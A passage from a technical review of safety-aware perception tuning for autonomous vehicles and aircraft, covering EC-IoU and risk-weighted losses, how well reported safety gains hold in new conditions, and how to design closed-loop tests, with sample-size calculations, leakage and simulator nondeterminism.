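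No plane turned in these encounters, and weather was not one of the variables. The 37% is therefore a safety gain in reference conditions, and there is no figure for other conditions to compare it with. Corso and colleagues don't claim that their method guarantees safety, and they say detectors designed this way need further testing before use.

### What the risk calculation takes for granted

The calculation assumes a particular controller, traffic pattern and error model. A change in weather can make the error model wrong even if the traffic stays the same. Suppose a detector has five more chances to find a plane after missing it once. If each chance succeeds 40% of the time, it misses all five in 8% of cases. If fog cuts the success rate to 10%, it misses all five in 59% of cases. An early miss is then far more dangerous than the original calculation implied, so both the loss and the choice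 of images would give it too little weight.

This arithmetic also treats each miss as independent of the one before, as the error model does once the state is known. In practice, a plane that blends into the background in one frame will probably do so in the next.

The method has two further limits for cars. First, its perception output must depend only on the current observation, which Corso and colleagues note excludes many systems that filter information over time. The tracker that Schreier and colleagues used is one such system. Second, the calculation uses a grid of states. The aircraft grid has about 108,000 combinations of altitude difference, vertical rate, time and previous order. On a street, with 20 values for each of four quantities, one pedestrian's position and velocity would require 160,000 combinations, and two pedestrians would require more than 25 billion. Corso and colleagues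 suggest approximating the risk for larger problems but leave this to future work.

### Extra credit for covering the near side

The usual measure of a box's quality is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. It treats all parts of the object alike. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, proposed an ego-centric version, in which "ego" means the vehicle itself. Each point of the true object gets a weight:

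weight of a point = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^k

The exponent k sets how much more the near side counts. For a car that spans 8 to 12 metres ahead, with k at 2, the near edge weighs (10/8)² = 1.56, the centre 1 and the far edge (10/12)² = 0.69. The weights then enter the overlap score:

EC-IoU = weighted overlap / (weighted area of true box + area of predicted box − area of overlap)

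Suppose a car is 8 to 12 metres ahead, and one detector places it at 7 to 11 metres and another at 9 to 13. Both boxes are the right size but one metre off, so both have an IoU of 0.60. If we consider only distance straight ahead, the closer box has an EC-IoU of 0.66 and the farther box 0.54. The loss is one minus the score, so it penalises the farther box more. Only a perfect match scores 1, so the loss also penalises the closer box, and a detector can't reach the lowest loss by reporting everything as nearer than it is.

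The effect weakens with distance. For the same car at 50 metres, the near edge has a weight of 1.09 and the far edge 0.92, so the result is close to ordinary IoU. The centre of every object has a weight of 1, so the formula doesn't give a pedestrian in the vehicle's lane more weight than a parked car. It also doesn't account for speed. Liao and colleagues suggest adding time to collision, road geometry and the intentions of other road users.

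EC-IoU also can't be used to score an object for which the detector produces no box, so a detector tuned with it still relies on its ordinary training to detect the pedestrian. In the aircraft study, by contrast, the risk function of Corso and colleagues penalises misses and ignores the accuracy of the box.

The formula's simplicity could be an advantage in new conditions, because it contains no traffic model, controller or error probabilities that could become wrong in another city. Fog doesn't change which side of a truck is nearest, but only a test in fog can show whether the detector can still locate that side.

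### How much of the improvement came from extra training?

The 2024 study fine-tuned PGD, a camera-based detector, on the public driving dataset KITTI, using ordinary IoU for one version and EC-IoU for another.

| Average precision on KITTI | Before | Further training with IoU | Further training with EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes, standard matching | 5.93 | 7.21 | 7.42 |
| All classes, EC-IoU matching | 7.23 | 9.36 | 10.07 |
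| Pedestrians, EC-IoU matching | 5.59 | 4.45 | 5.26 |

Further training with EC-IoU raised the safety-oriented score for all classes by 2.84 points, compared with 2.13 points for further training with ordinary IoU, so three quarters of the apparent benefit did not depend on the safety weighting. The figures are the best of ten runs, which favours the method whose results vary more between runs.

The safety-oriented score for pedestrians fell after tuning, but less with EC-IoU than with IoU. Liao and colleagues point to pedestrians' small size and their low number in the data, 4,487 against 28,742 cars. They add that close pedestrians, for which the weighting matters most, are less common in such recordings than close cars. A method that leaves pedestrians slightly worse off could reduce crashes on a motorway and increase them near a school. The test covers only detection, so it can't show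 whether either happens.

### Fewer planned collisions on recorded drives

In the SparseDrive experiment from the first section, published in April 2026, Liao and colleagues used the EC-IoU loss as the safety term. They left the other losses and settings unchanged and averaged the results over ten training trials on nuScenes.

| Measure | Original loss | EC-IoU, k = 2 | EC-IoU, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
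| Planned-collision rate | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |
| General detection score | 52.43 | 51.68 | 51.46 |
| IoU of detected objects | 43.97 | 43.67 | 43.51 |
| EC-IoU of detected objects | 42.46 | 43.15 | 43.25 |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |

A larger exponent consistently goes with better coverage of the near side, slightly worse general detection and fewer planned collisions (30% fewer when k is 4). Ten trials are more than most studies of this kind run, but the paper gives only the averages, so it's hard to judge how much the collision rate varies between trials.

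Liao and colleagues call this an improvement in system-level safety, but the open-loop test only checks whether each planned path would hit something in the nuScenes recording. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) warns that collision rates from such tests are biased because the vehicle and other road users don't interact. It also found that several methods kept the vehicle's heading fixed when checking for collisions, which caused them to miss some collisions and report false ones.

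Two papers give further reason not to assume that the 30% would carry over to closed-loop driving. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved training stages of its own driving model and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. It suggests that this is because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the vehicle. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* attributes the weak correlation between its own collision score and closed-loop driving to most methods already scoring near the maximum, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

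SparseDrive's planned-collision rate also has little room to fall, since it is about 0.1% before any tuning. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test, the original SparseDrive collided in 52.7% of runs, according to *CriticalScenes* (2026), which tuned the planner on generated crash scenes. The two rates measure different things, but the gap shows how few dangerous situations the recordings contain. Nobody seems to have tested the EC-IoU version in NeuroNCAP.

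It's also hard to credit the improvement to perception alone, because SparseDrive's planner trains together with its detector, and a change to the detection loss alters both. The comparison by Fan and colleagues is smaller but easier to interpret because its controller is fixed.

### A detection score that tracks collisions

If a detection score could predict collisions well, researchers could test a tuned detector in many conditions without driving it. Liao and colleagues offer such a score, NDS-USC:

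NDS-USC = ½ × (nuScenes detection score + average coverage score)

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives half its weight to mean average precision and half to errors in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. The coverage score applies to objects the detector has found. It multiplies the share of the object that the predicted box covers in the camera view by a factor that drops below 1 when the near side of the box is too far away.

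The evidence for the score comes from *USC*, an earlier study by the same group (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). They started with two camera-based detectors and fine-tuned one of them, PGD, ten times, five with an ordinary loss and five with a safety-oriented one. The safety-oriented loss, a forerunner of EC-IoU, rewards boxes for enclosing the whole object. They then tested all twelve detectors in 100 simulated drives each. In each drive, the car follows a set path through a car park to a parking space while a pedestrian crosses, and it brakes fully if it detects an object within braking range.

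| Detection score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Average coverage score | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

The correlations therefore rest on twelve detectors, at least ten of them versions of PGD. With twelve independent detectors, a rough 95% range would be 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC and 0.21 to 0.91 for mean average precision. These ranges overlap, and versions of one detector provide less information than twelve separate designs. NDS alone did better across the 16 detectors that Schreier and colleagues tested, where its correlation with collisions was 0.907, so the extra value of the coverage score is clear only in the parking test.

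The parking runs varied the pedestrian's type and speed, the moment of crossing and the lighting, but the study pools all the runs into one collision rate per detector. The score could therefore predict collisions well by day and poorly in the dark without the difference being visible in the published correlation.

The test did go beyond the training conditions in one respect. The group fine-tuned the detectors on real street images from nuScenes, then tested them on drives through a simulated car park, and the paper mentions no further training on simulated images. It reports that versions with higher safety-oriented scores generally collided less, which is mildly encouraging. But it doesn't give the collision rates or report comparable drives in conditions closer to the training data, so readers can't calculate how much of the safety gain was retained.

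### Using the correlation outside the car park

The 2026 paper goes further and uses the correlation to estimate crashes at a road junction. It compares detectors that use only the vehicle's sensors with detectors that also receive data from roadside cameras and lidar. The best version with roadside data scores 7.5 points higher on a safety-oriented form of average precision. Liao and colleagues convert this into crashes with a straight-line formula:

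reduction = 0.8 × (2.34 / 5) × 7.5 = 2.81 collisions a year

The 0.8 is a cautious value based on the parking study, 2.34 is the assumed spread of the yearly collision count, and 5 is the assumed spread of detection scores. These values give an estimate of 2.67 collisions a year at the junction, down from 5.48.

Liao and colleagues say that this relies on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop tests. The correlation comes from a slow parking manoeuvre with one pedestrian, and may not hold at a junction with turning cars and cyclists. It also compares detectors that are mostly versions of the same one, and doesn't establish how many crashes an extra point of accuracy prevents.

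The comparison also showed a possible problem with changing a vehicle's sensors. With camera data only, adding the roadside view raised ordinary average precision for objects visible from the vehicle from 28.56% to 54.11%. When EC-IoU was used for matching, the higher figure fell to 43.33%, because the detector tended to place objects slightly too far from the vehicle. EC-IoU tuning should correct this kind of error, but the paper leaves testing this to future work, along with reliability under distribution shift in general.

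### Other recent work on safety-aware detection

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 come close to testing a safety-aware detector in new conditions, but each leaves out a necessary part. *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) gives extra weight in the loss to rare classes of people on or near the road, such as cyclists, which substantially improved recall for those classes. The paper also reports better performance in bad weather but credits this to slight alterations of the training images, not to the weighted loss. It measures detection but not collisions.

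*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) includes closed-loop driving tests on 155 CARLA routes, each with three versions of the traffic. Its method chooses where in the image to run the detector based on how the planner would react to hypothetical objects. The detector does not change, so this is not safety tuning. According to the paper, the experiment describes braking behaviour, not driving safety.

Other papers propose safety measures but do not train models on them. *EPSM* (2025) scores a missed object by how soon the vehicle would reach it or pass close to it, and by how severe a collision would be. Such a measure could be used for training, as the coverage score was, and would account for time to collision, which EC-IoU does not.

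For PGD, half of the necessary comparison has been done, at least for detection. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* tested the ordinary version on clean nuScenes images and on images with added weather effects, sensor noise and changes to objects, which reduced its accuracy by varying amounts. Liao and colleagues already have the version tuned with EC-IoU and its base model. On clean images, the tuning raised the NDS-USC score from 64.19 to 65.36, averaged over three runs. Running both versions on the altered images would show whether that gain of about one point remains, but testing whether it prevents any collisions would require closed-loop driving.

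## Which scenarios should be tested, and how many runs are needed?

The choice of scenarios determines which failures a test can reveal. Fan and colleagues tested on one new map, Corso and colleagues on nearly head-on encounters, and Liao and colleagues in one car park. A test also needs enough runs to tell whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. Measuring how much of a safety gain is retained in unseen conditions takes far more runs than measuring a crash rate, because it compares two differences, each with its own error.

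### Random drives and rare crashes

The most direct method is to draw scenarios at random from ordinary traffic. Each kind of situation then appears in the test about as often as on the road, so the share of runs that fail estimates the failure rate. The difference between the two models' shares estimates the safety gain, but only for traffic like the sample. For example, random drives in a city with few cyclists can't be used to estimate the gain in a city with many.

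This method is slow for good systems because they rarely crash. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle moves into the truck's lane while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. A simple textbook driving model crashed in 40% of its runs.

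A clean record still leaves room for some failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

After 2,000 collision-free runs, the upper limit on the collision rate is 0.15%, or about one collision in every 670 such cut-ins. If a base model and a tuned model both complete 2,000 runs without a collision, tuning could still have raised or lowered the collision rate by up to about 0.15 percentage points. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million collision-free runs.

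### Held-out maps and leakage

A held-out map is one that developers use only for testing. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses two CARLA benchmarks. LAV keeps towns 2 and 5 out of the training data and tests only there, while Longest6 tests on 36 routes in the six towns used for training. Longest6 is still harder because its traffic is denser, so comparing a model's scores on the two benchmarks can't show how much worse it drives in unfamiliar places.

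Leakage occurs when test material, or something very close to it, also appears in training. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found severe leakage in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark of recorded scenes from four cities. In the original split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They re-split the data so that training and test scenes came from separate areas, trained whole driving systems on each split, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither split used for training.

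When trained on the new version, the three systems that use cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out of 100), while a baseline that uses only the vehicle's own motion scored 1.5 points lower. One system, DiffusionDrive, lost 6.9 points where a training drive from the original version had passed the same spot in the same direction, but only 0.7 points elsewhere. The original scores therefore partly measured how well the systems remembered the test locations.

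Leakage also changed the differences between systems. DiffusionDrive's lead over another system, LTF, shrank from 6.4 points to 4.2, while a third system, DrivoR, extended its lead over DiffusionDrive from 5.7 points to 8.3. Leakage could likewise make a safety gain look too large or too small.

Simulated test scenes can leak into training even when the two sets share no location. Suppose a program generates cut-ins by drawing speeds, gaps and timings from fixed ranges, and an experimenter uses half of the scenes for training and half for testing. No test scene is an exact copy, but the tuned model has been trained on every kind of cut-in in the test. Any safety gain it shows is therefore a gain in reference conditions, even if a paper calls the scenes "unseen". *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) similarly criticises existing CARLA benchmarks for typically reusing training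 scenarios at test time. To test a new kind of scene, the experimenter has to hold back a whole type of behaviour from training or use a separate generator for the test scenes.

### Parameter grids

A parameter grid varies one or more features of a scene in steps. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) uses grids to find where a driving system's behaviour changes. In one set of CARLA scenes, two parked cars narrow the road in 12 steps, from a gap of 3.64 metres to none. At each width, the paper estimates how likely the system is to attempt to pass and how likely it is to pass without contact.

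A grid of scenarios can show exactly where tuning helps. Suppose the base model leads to a collision whenever a pedestrian steps out less than 14 metres away, and the tuned model only when the distance is below 12. The whole safety gain then comes from pedestrians who step out between 12 and 14 metres away. If this happens in 1% of drives in the reference conditions and 0.2% in the new ones, the retained gain is 0.2, although each model behaves the same at a given distance in both conditions. The grid doesn't show how often each scenario occurs, so it can't give the gain by itself. It also grows quickly, since five features with ten values each make 100,000 combinations.

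Bulat and colleagues include gaps that are too narrow to pass, where the right decision is to stop. CARLA's usual driving score rewards progress along the route, and at these widths it gave 52.2 points to a system that hit the parked cars in every run, but between 37.8 and 40.6 to three systems that always stopped. When the same method was used on a warehouse robot's navigation model, two fine-tuned versions passed more gaps cleanly than the original but no longer stopped at blocked ones, which a test with only passable gaps would have missed.

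### Risk-weighted sampling

Risk-weighted sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for the excess. Corso and colleagues used risk weights to select training images, and a tester could use similar weights to select scenarios. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) describes the standard correction, importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test:

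estimated failure rate = (1 / n) × sum of p(x) / q(x) over all failed runs

In the following invented example, dangerous cut-ins make up 1% of ordinary drives but 50% of tests.

| Model | Failures in cut-ins | Failures in other drives | Raw failure rate in the test | Reweighted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 0.1% | 10.05% | 0.299% |
| Tuned | 10% | 0.2% | 5.10% | 0.298% |

Tuning roughly halves the raw failure rate but barely changes the corrected one. To correct the rate, each failed cut-in gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each failure in another drive gets 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. In 10,000 tests, the base model fails in 1,000 cut-ins and 5 other drives, for a weighted total of 20 + 9.9 = 29.9. The tuned model fails in 500 cut-ins and 10 other drives, for 10 + 19.8 = 29.8. The five extra failures in other drives cancel out almost all the benefit of the 500 fewer failures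 in cut-ins.

The five extra failures could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 tests per model, the standard error of the gain is about 0.08 percentage points, the same as for 10,000 random drives. Half the tests are cut-ins, but most of the uncertainty comes from the other drives. Reducing cut-ins to 10% of the tests would lower the standard error to about 0.06 points.

A tester can use the same runs to estimate the gain for a different mix of traffic. In a city where cut-ins make up 5% of drives, the base model would fail in 1.095% of drives and the tuned model in 0.690%, a gain of 0.405 percentage points. This assumes each model's failure rate within each type of drive stays the same. Fog would probably change those rates, so the tester would need new runs in fog.

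Importance sampling works only if the test includes every kind of scenario that can lead to failure. According to *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025), these methods can miss less likely kinds of failure and then give a biased estimate. In the example, a tester who samples only cut-ins would report a gain of 0.1 points, because the tuned model's extra failures all happen in other drives. This error is especially likely in a comparison if the tester bases the weights on the base model's weaknesses, because tuning may have created new ones. Including a good share of ordinary drives reduces the risk.

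Recent work has focused on making the estimates more efficient and bounding their error. *Enhanced Importance Sampling* searches for failures in a transformed version of the scenario space, and its tests include simulated racing and ground avoidance for aircraft. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bound holds with a stated confidence after a limited number of samples. Neither paper compares a safety-tuned perception model with its base model.

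### Adversarial search and retraining on failures

Adversarial search looks for failures and does not aim to represent ordinary traffic. Warner and colleagues used two such methods on the truck planner that had completed 2,000 random runs without failing. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning program chooses the position errors and receives more reward for likely errors that bring the vehicles together. In diffusion-based failure sampling, a generative model learns from the most dangerous 30% of its own samples and then produces new ones.

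| Method | Runs | Share that ended in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

Both search methods selected errors that cause crashes, so none of their figures is a crash rate. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern and relied on much less likely errors than the diffusion method did. The diffusion method found nine collisions. Warner and colleagues class four as unavoidable, because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and five as planner failures.

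This kind of search can show that a tuned model still has failures, or has acquired new ones, but it can't measure the safety gain. If a search makes the base model crash in 95% of runs and the tuned model in 90%, the tuned model may be slightly safer, or the search may have worked less well against it. Warner and colleagues also altered the planner's input directly, which bypasses the perception model. To compare two perception models, the search would have to change the scene or the sensor data.

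Some researchers use the failures they find to improve the system and then search again. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) start with a controller and search for simulated drives in which it breaks a safety rule. They use these counterexamples to fit a simple model of the perception system's errors, design a controller that can tolerate those errors, and repeat the search. The process stops when the search finds no further failure within a fixed number of attempts. They leave the perception system unchanged, and contrast their method with a related one, counterexample-guided data augmentation, which uses such failures to make the perception system more accurate.

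Both methods retrain the model on the failures they find, so those failures can't also serve as the test. A new search with the same program is also a weak test, because retraining has removed the failures that program finds most easily. A random or risk-weighted sample of scenarios not used in retraining would be better.

### Testing only where the base model failed

Testing the tuned model only on scenes where the base model crashed can show a safety gain that doesn't exist. Suppose the base model has a 50% chance of crashing in each of 1,000 scenes, and the experimenter keeps the 500 or so in which it crashes. An identical copy of the base model would crash in only about 250 of those, so it would appear to have halved the failures. This happens because the scenes were selected for how one run turned out, and the copy still has a 50% chance of crashing in each.

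Running the base model again on the selected scenes reveals the error, because it too will crash in only about 250 of them. The new runs give a fair comparison for those scenes, but they can't show whether the tuned model has started to crash in the 500 scenes that the experimenter discarded.

Repeating runs unequally has a similar effect. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) compared random testing that runs each scene once with a version that runs each scene several times and keeps the worst result. The second version found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the system and simulator. Keeping the worst result is useful for finding faults, but it makes a comparison unfair if one model gets ten runs and the other gets one. A model with a 10% chance of crashing in a scene has a 65% chance of crashing at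 least once in ten runs.

Discarding scenes with unstable results is another form of selection. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests changed outcome between runs, and leaves them out of its dataset. In a test of safety tuning, unstable scenes are often close calls, where detecting a pedestrian slightly earlier might prevent the crash, so leaving them out could hide a real safety gain.

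### The four-cell design

The four-cell design tests both models in both sets of conditions. In this invented example, the gain falls by half:

| Conditions | Base model: collisions | Tuned model: collisions | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| New | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |

Within each row, both models should be tested on the same scenarios with the same random seeds, the numbers that set the simulator's random choices, such as when a pedestrian starts to cross. When the new condition is fog, the experimenter can also use the same scenarios in both rows and change only the fog. When the new condition is a new map, scenarios can't be matched exactly between rows, although *Fail2Drive* pairs routes at the same location to test other kinds of change.

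Mallak and Maalouf used much of this design to test whole driving systems. They ran 100 drives in familiar conditions and 100 in new ones for each configuration, with the same routes and seeds for all the models compared. They analysed matched drives in pairs and applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons. Without it, a study that tests 20 kinds of weather would on average find one "significant" change even if there were no real changes.

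### How many runs?

The usual standards are 5% significance and 80% power. The first means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the second an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. If the two models' true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the required number of independent runs per model is approximately:

runs = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

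Distinguishing a 2% collision rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 runs per model. With 100 runs per model, an experimenter could reliably detect a fall from 20% to 7%. Reliably detecting a smaller fall, from 20% to 10%, takes about 200 runs per model.

Showing that the gain has halved takes many more runs, because the change to detect is only half a percentage point and all four failure rates add uncertainty. For the rates in the table above, the test needs about 20,000 runs per cell, or 80,000 in total. At the speed of the truck simulation, about 47 seconds per run, this would take 44 days on one machine. Testing a perception model would probably take longer, because it also requires simulating the sensor data and running the detector.

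If a smaller study finds no significant change in the gain, that doesn't show the gain persisted. With a few hundred runs per cell, the test would usually fail to detect a drop by half.

Pairing, which means testing both models on the same scenarios, can reduce the number of runs needed because neither model can get a harder set by chance. Only the scenarios where exactly one model crashes help to tell the models apart.

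| Question | Independent runs | Paired runs, best case |
|---|---|---|
| Did tuning cut collisions from 2% to 1%? | 2,300 per model | 780 scenarios, each run with both models |
| Did a one-point gain halve? | 20,000 per cell | 4,700 scenarios per condition, each run with both models |

The best case assumes that the tuned model crashes only where the base model also crashes. If half of the tuned model's crashes happen where the base model does not crash, answering the first question takes about 1,600 scenarios instead of 780.

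All these figures assume that the scenarios are independent. Scenes from the same recorded drive share a road, weather and traffic, so a model often succeeds or fails on them together. If outcomes within a drive have a correlation of 0.1, 2,300 scenes from 100 drives provide about as much information as 720 independent ones. Poh and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes.

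Replacing the perception model with a faster approximation could make large tests more practical. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to imitate two lidar detectors. Each network uses information such as an object's position, its speed and how much of it is hidden to predict whether the detector would find the object and what position it would report. This cut computing time by a factor of 20.

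However, their substitute can't produce false alarms, so a test that uses it wouldn't show whether a tuned model brakes for objects that aren't there. It also imitates a detector only in the conditions its training data came from. A four-cell test would need a substitute for each model that works in both sets of conditions, and the substitutes' errors would have to be smaller than the difference between the two models.

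### When a simulator doesn't repeat itself

Pairing works best if a scenario gives the same result each time the same model drives it, but in CARLA the results often vary. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that CARLA's vehicles took noticeably different paths in repeated runs with identical starting conditions.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin measured how much simulation nondeterminism affects test results. They ran a whole driving system ten times through each of 220 short CARLA scenarios and counted its violations of each rule. The counts differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 of those had at least three different outcomes. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sped ahead and cut in during some runs, causing a severe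 crash, but stayed behind in others, causing a milder collision.

Collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable results, while collisions with pedestrians varied little. Osikowicz and colleagues mention a known fault in this CARLA version's collision detection as a possible cause. In 217 scenarios, the runs began to differ within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that the main cause is how the simulator sets up a scene. A simpler simulator, MetaDrive, gave different outcomes in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, though with a different driving system and easier tasks.

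Amini and colleagues found large differences between set-ups too. Across five combinations of simulator and driving system, the share of tests that switched between pass and fail when repeated ranged from 1% to 74%. In CARLA, a system with separate perception and planning gave considerably more repeatable results than one that goes directly from sensors to driving commands. This is encouraging for tests of perception models, which need that separation anyway.

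Bulat and colleagues report that fixing the seed doesn't reproduce a CARLA run, so they treat repeated runs as separate random draws. If the outcome of a scenario is mostly chance, the two models will rarely crash in the same runs, and the number of scenarios needed rises back towards 2,300. An experimenter can measure this randomness by running the base model twice on the same scenarios and seeds. If the result changes in 5% of scenarios, finding that the base and tuned models differ in about 5% would not be evidence of a gain.

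More runs in one simulator can average out chance variation, but they can't correct a bias in how that simulator represents driving. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping model that reaches its destination in three simulators but takes a different path in each, failing the test in two and passing in the third. A safety gain that appears in only one simulator may depend on that simulator's physics or graphics.

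### Why training must be repeated

Even 20,000 runs per cell measure only the particular models tested. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so another training run with the same method may produce a safer or more dangerous model. *MOVER* (2026), a paper on a driving planner, includes two versions of a comparison method that differ only in the training seed. They completed 172 and 167 of 220 closed-loop routes (78.18% and 75.91%). Some of that difference may come from the simulator, but it could still be mistaken for an effect of safety tuning.

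The variation can also be tiny. *CLOVER* (2026), another planning paper, reports that its NAVSIM score changed by less than 0.02 points across three training seeds. NAVSIM scoring has no randomness of its own. The score is also an average over more than 12,000 recorded scenes, so the number of rare crashes could still vary between seeds without changing the score much.

The test scenarios should stay fixed while the training seeds vary. *DriveDNA* (2026), which covers models that identify driving styles, first used one seed to control both the training and the choice of test drives, and one run showed an improvement of 1.16 units. With the test drives fixed, the same model's improvement was 0.07.

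A claim about a tuning method needs enough training runs as well as enough drives. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) tests each trained model on 60 drives per held-out town but calculates its margins of error from the variation between training seeds. If three pairs of base and tuned models show safety gains of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 points, the average gain is 1 point, but the 95% range is −0.2 to 2.2, so the method may have no benefit. More drives would measure each pair more precisely but would not show how the next training run would turn out. Ten pairs with the same average and spread would narrow the range to between 0.6 and 1.4 points.

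## Do safety gains carry over to driving situations absent from training?

Nobody seems to have tuned a perception model for safety and then compared it with its base model in several kinds of unfamiliar scenario. The closest evidence comes from planners and from driving systems that turn sensor data directly into a path. In some of these studies, the gain from tuning carried over to new streets or a new simulator. However, the new scenes often resembled the training scenes in other ways, and one prominent result comes from test crashes generated by the same program as the training crashes.

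### Driving systems on altered routes

Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, runs driving systems on 100 ordinary CARLA routes and on an altered version of each. The two routes in a pair share a location and traffic settings, and only one thing changes. For example, an animal crosses the road where a pedestrian crossed before. The routes average 219 metres, and the benchmark's rules forbid training on the altered scenes. There are 17 scenario classes in four categories:

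| Category | Scenario classes | Correct response | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Fully blocked road; wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road on it; pedestrians walking in the lane; pedestrian crossing beside roadworks | Stop, wait or follow | 53.6% |
| Appearance (steering) | Oddly parked cars; rearranged roadworks; unfamiliar obstacles | Steer around | 33.6% |
| Appearance (braking) | Animals; obscured stop signs; a car ahead braking without brake lights; an ordinary car taking the right of way; pedestrians emerging from behind unfamiliar objects | Slow down or stop | 7.2% |
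| Harmless changes | Roadworks beside the road; roadworks in the opposite lane; pictures on bus stops; obstacles outside the vehicle's path; crowds on the pavement | Drive on | 4.4% |

The drops are in a score that combines CARLA's driving score with the success rate (the share of routes completed without a violation), averaged over the four strongest of the seven systems tested. Across all seven, the success rate alone fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. The success rate of SimLingo, which uses one camera and a language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a drop of 24 percentage points, or 31%.

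The differences between categories partly reflect how the pairs are built. An animal route is paired with a pedestrian route, so the vehicle has to brake in both. A fully blocked road is paired with the same road without an obstacle. Even a system that had practised on blocked roads would probably do worse there than on a clear road, so the 53.6% reflects added difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The altered routes can still be driven. A rule-based program that knows every object's true position succeeded on 95.3% of them after Gerstenecker and colleagues extended it to cover the new scenes.

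### Failures with perfect perception

One of the seven systems, PlanT 2.0, is a planner that receives true object positions from the simulator. Its success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.0%, the largest relative fall of the seven. When roadworks had the large warning sign but no traffic cones, its score fell from 100 to 0. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that it had learned to treat cones as the cue for changing lanes. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way.

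Tuning a perception model could not have prevented these failures, because the planner already had perfect information. Other failures began in perception. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, hit large obstacles because it put no box around them, even though they showed up clearly in its lidar data. HiP-AD, a camera-based system, was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if the animal had visible, human-like legs. Both systems reacted better to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles.

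Safety tuning might reduce such misses, but the methods described earlier all weight errors on labelled objects, so they may not help a detector detect kinds of objects that had no label in training. Detection is also not always enough. On one blocked road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to continue at full speed.

### Newer systems and a base model with its adapted version

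Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, list later results on Fail2Drive:

| System | Success, ordinary routes | Success, altered routes | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 2.2 times |
| BLUE (adapted SimLingo) | 84.0% | 59.0% | 2.6 times |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 1.9 times |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 4.4 times |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 5 times |

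BridgeDrive has the highest success rate on both unaltered and altered routes, but it fails five times as often on the altered ones. Despite this lead, in the test by Bulat and colleagues with two parked cars, BridgeDrive hit the cars in all 12 runs where the gap was too narrow, while TFv6 stopped in all 12. Learning to stop in one situation also didn't guarantee stopping in another. Systems that reliably stopped in this test still rarely waited for a break in oncoming traffic before turning left.

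Most of these results measure the robustness of a single system, not whether a gain from tuning carries over to new situations. Only SimLingo and BLUE allow a comparison between a base model and its adapted version, and BLUE is not tuned for safety. SimLingo writes a short text about the scene before it chooses an action. Ling and colleagues found that this text helps on some routes and hurts on others, so they built BLUE by adding a small network that decides at each moment whether to write the text. They trained this network on how often each option completed a route successfully.

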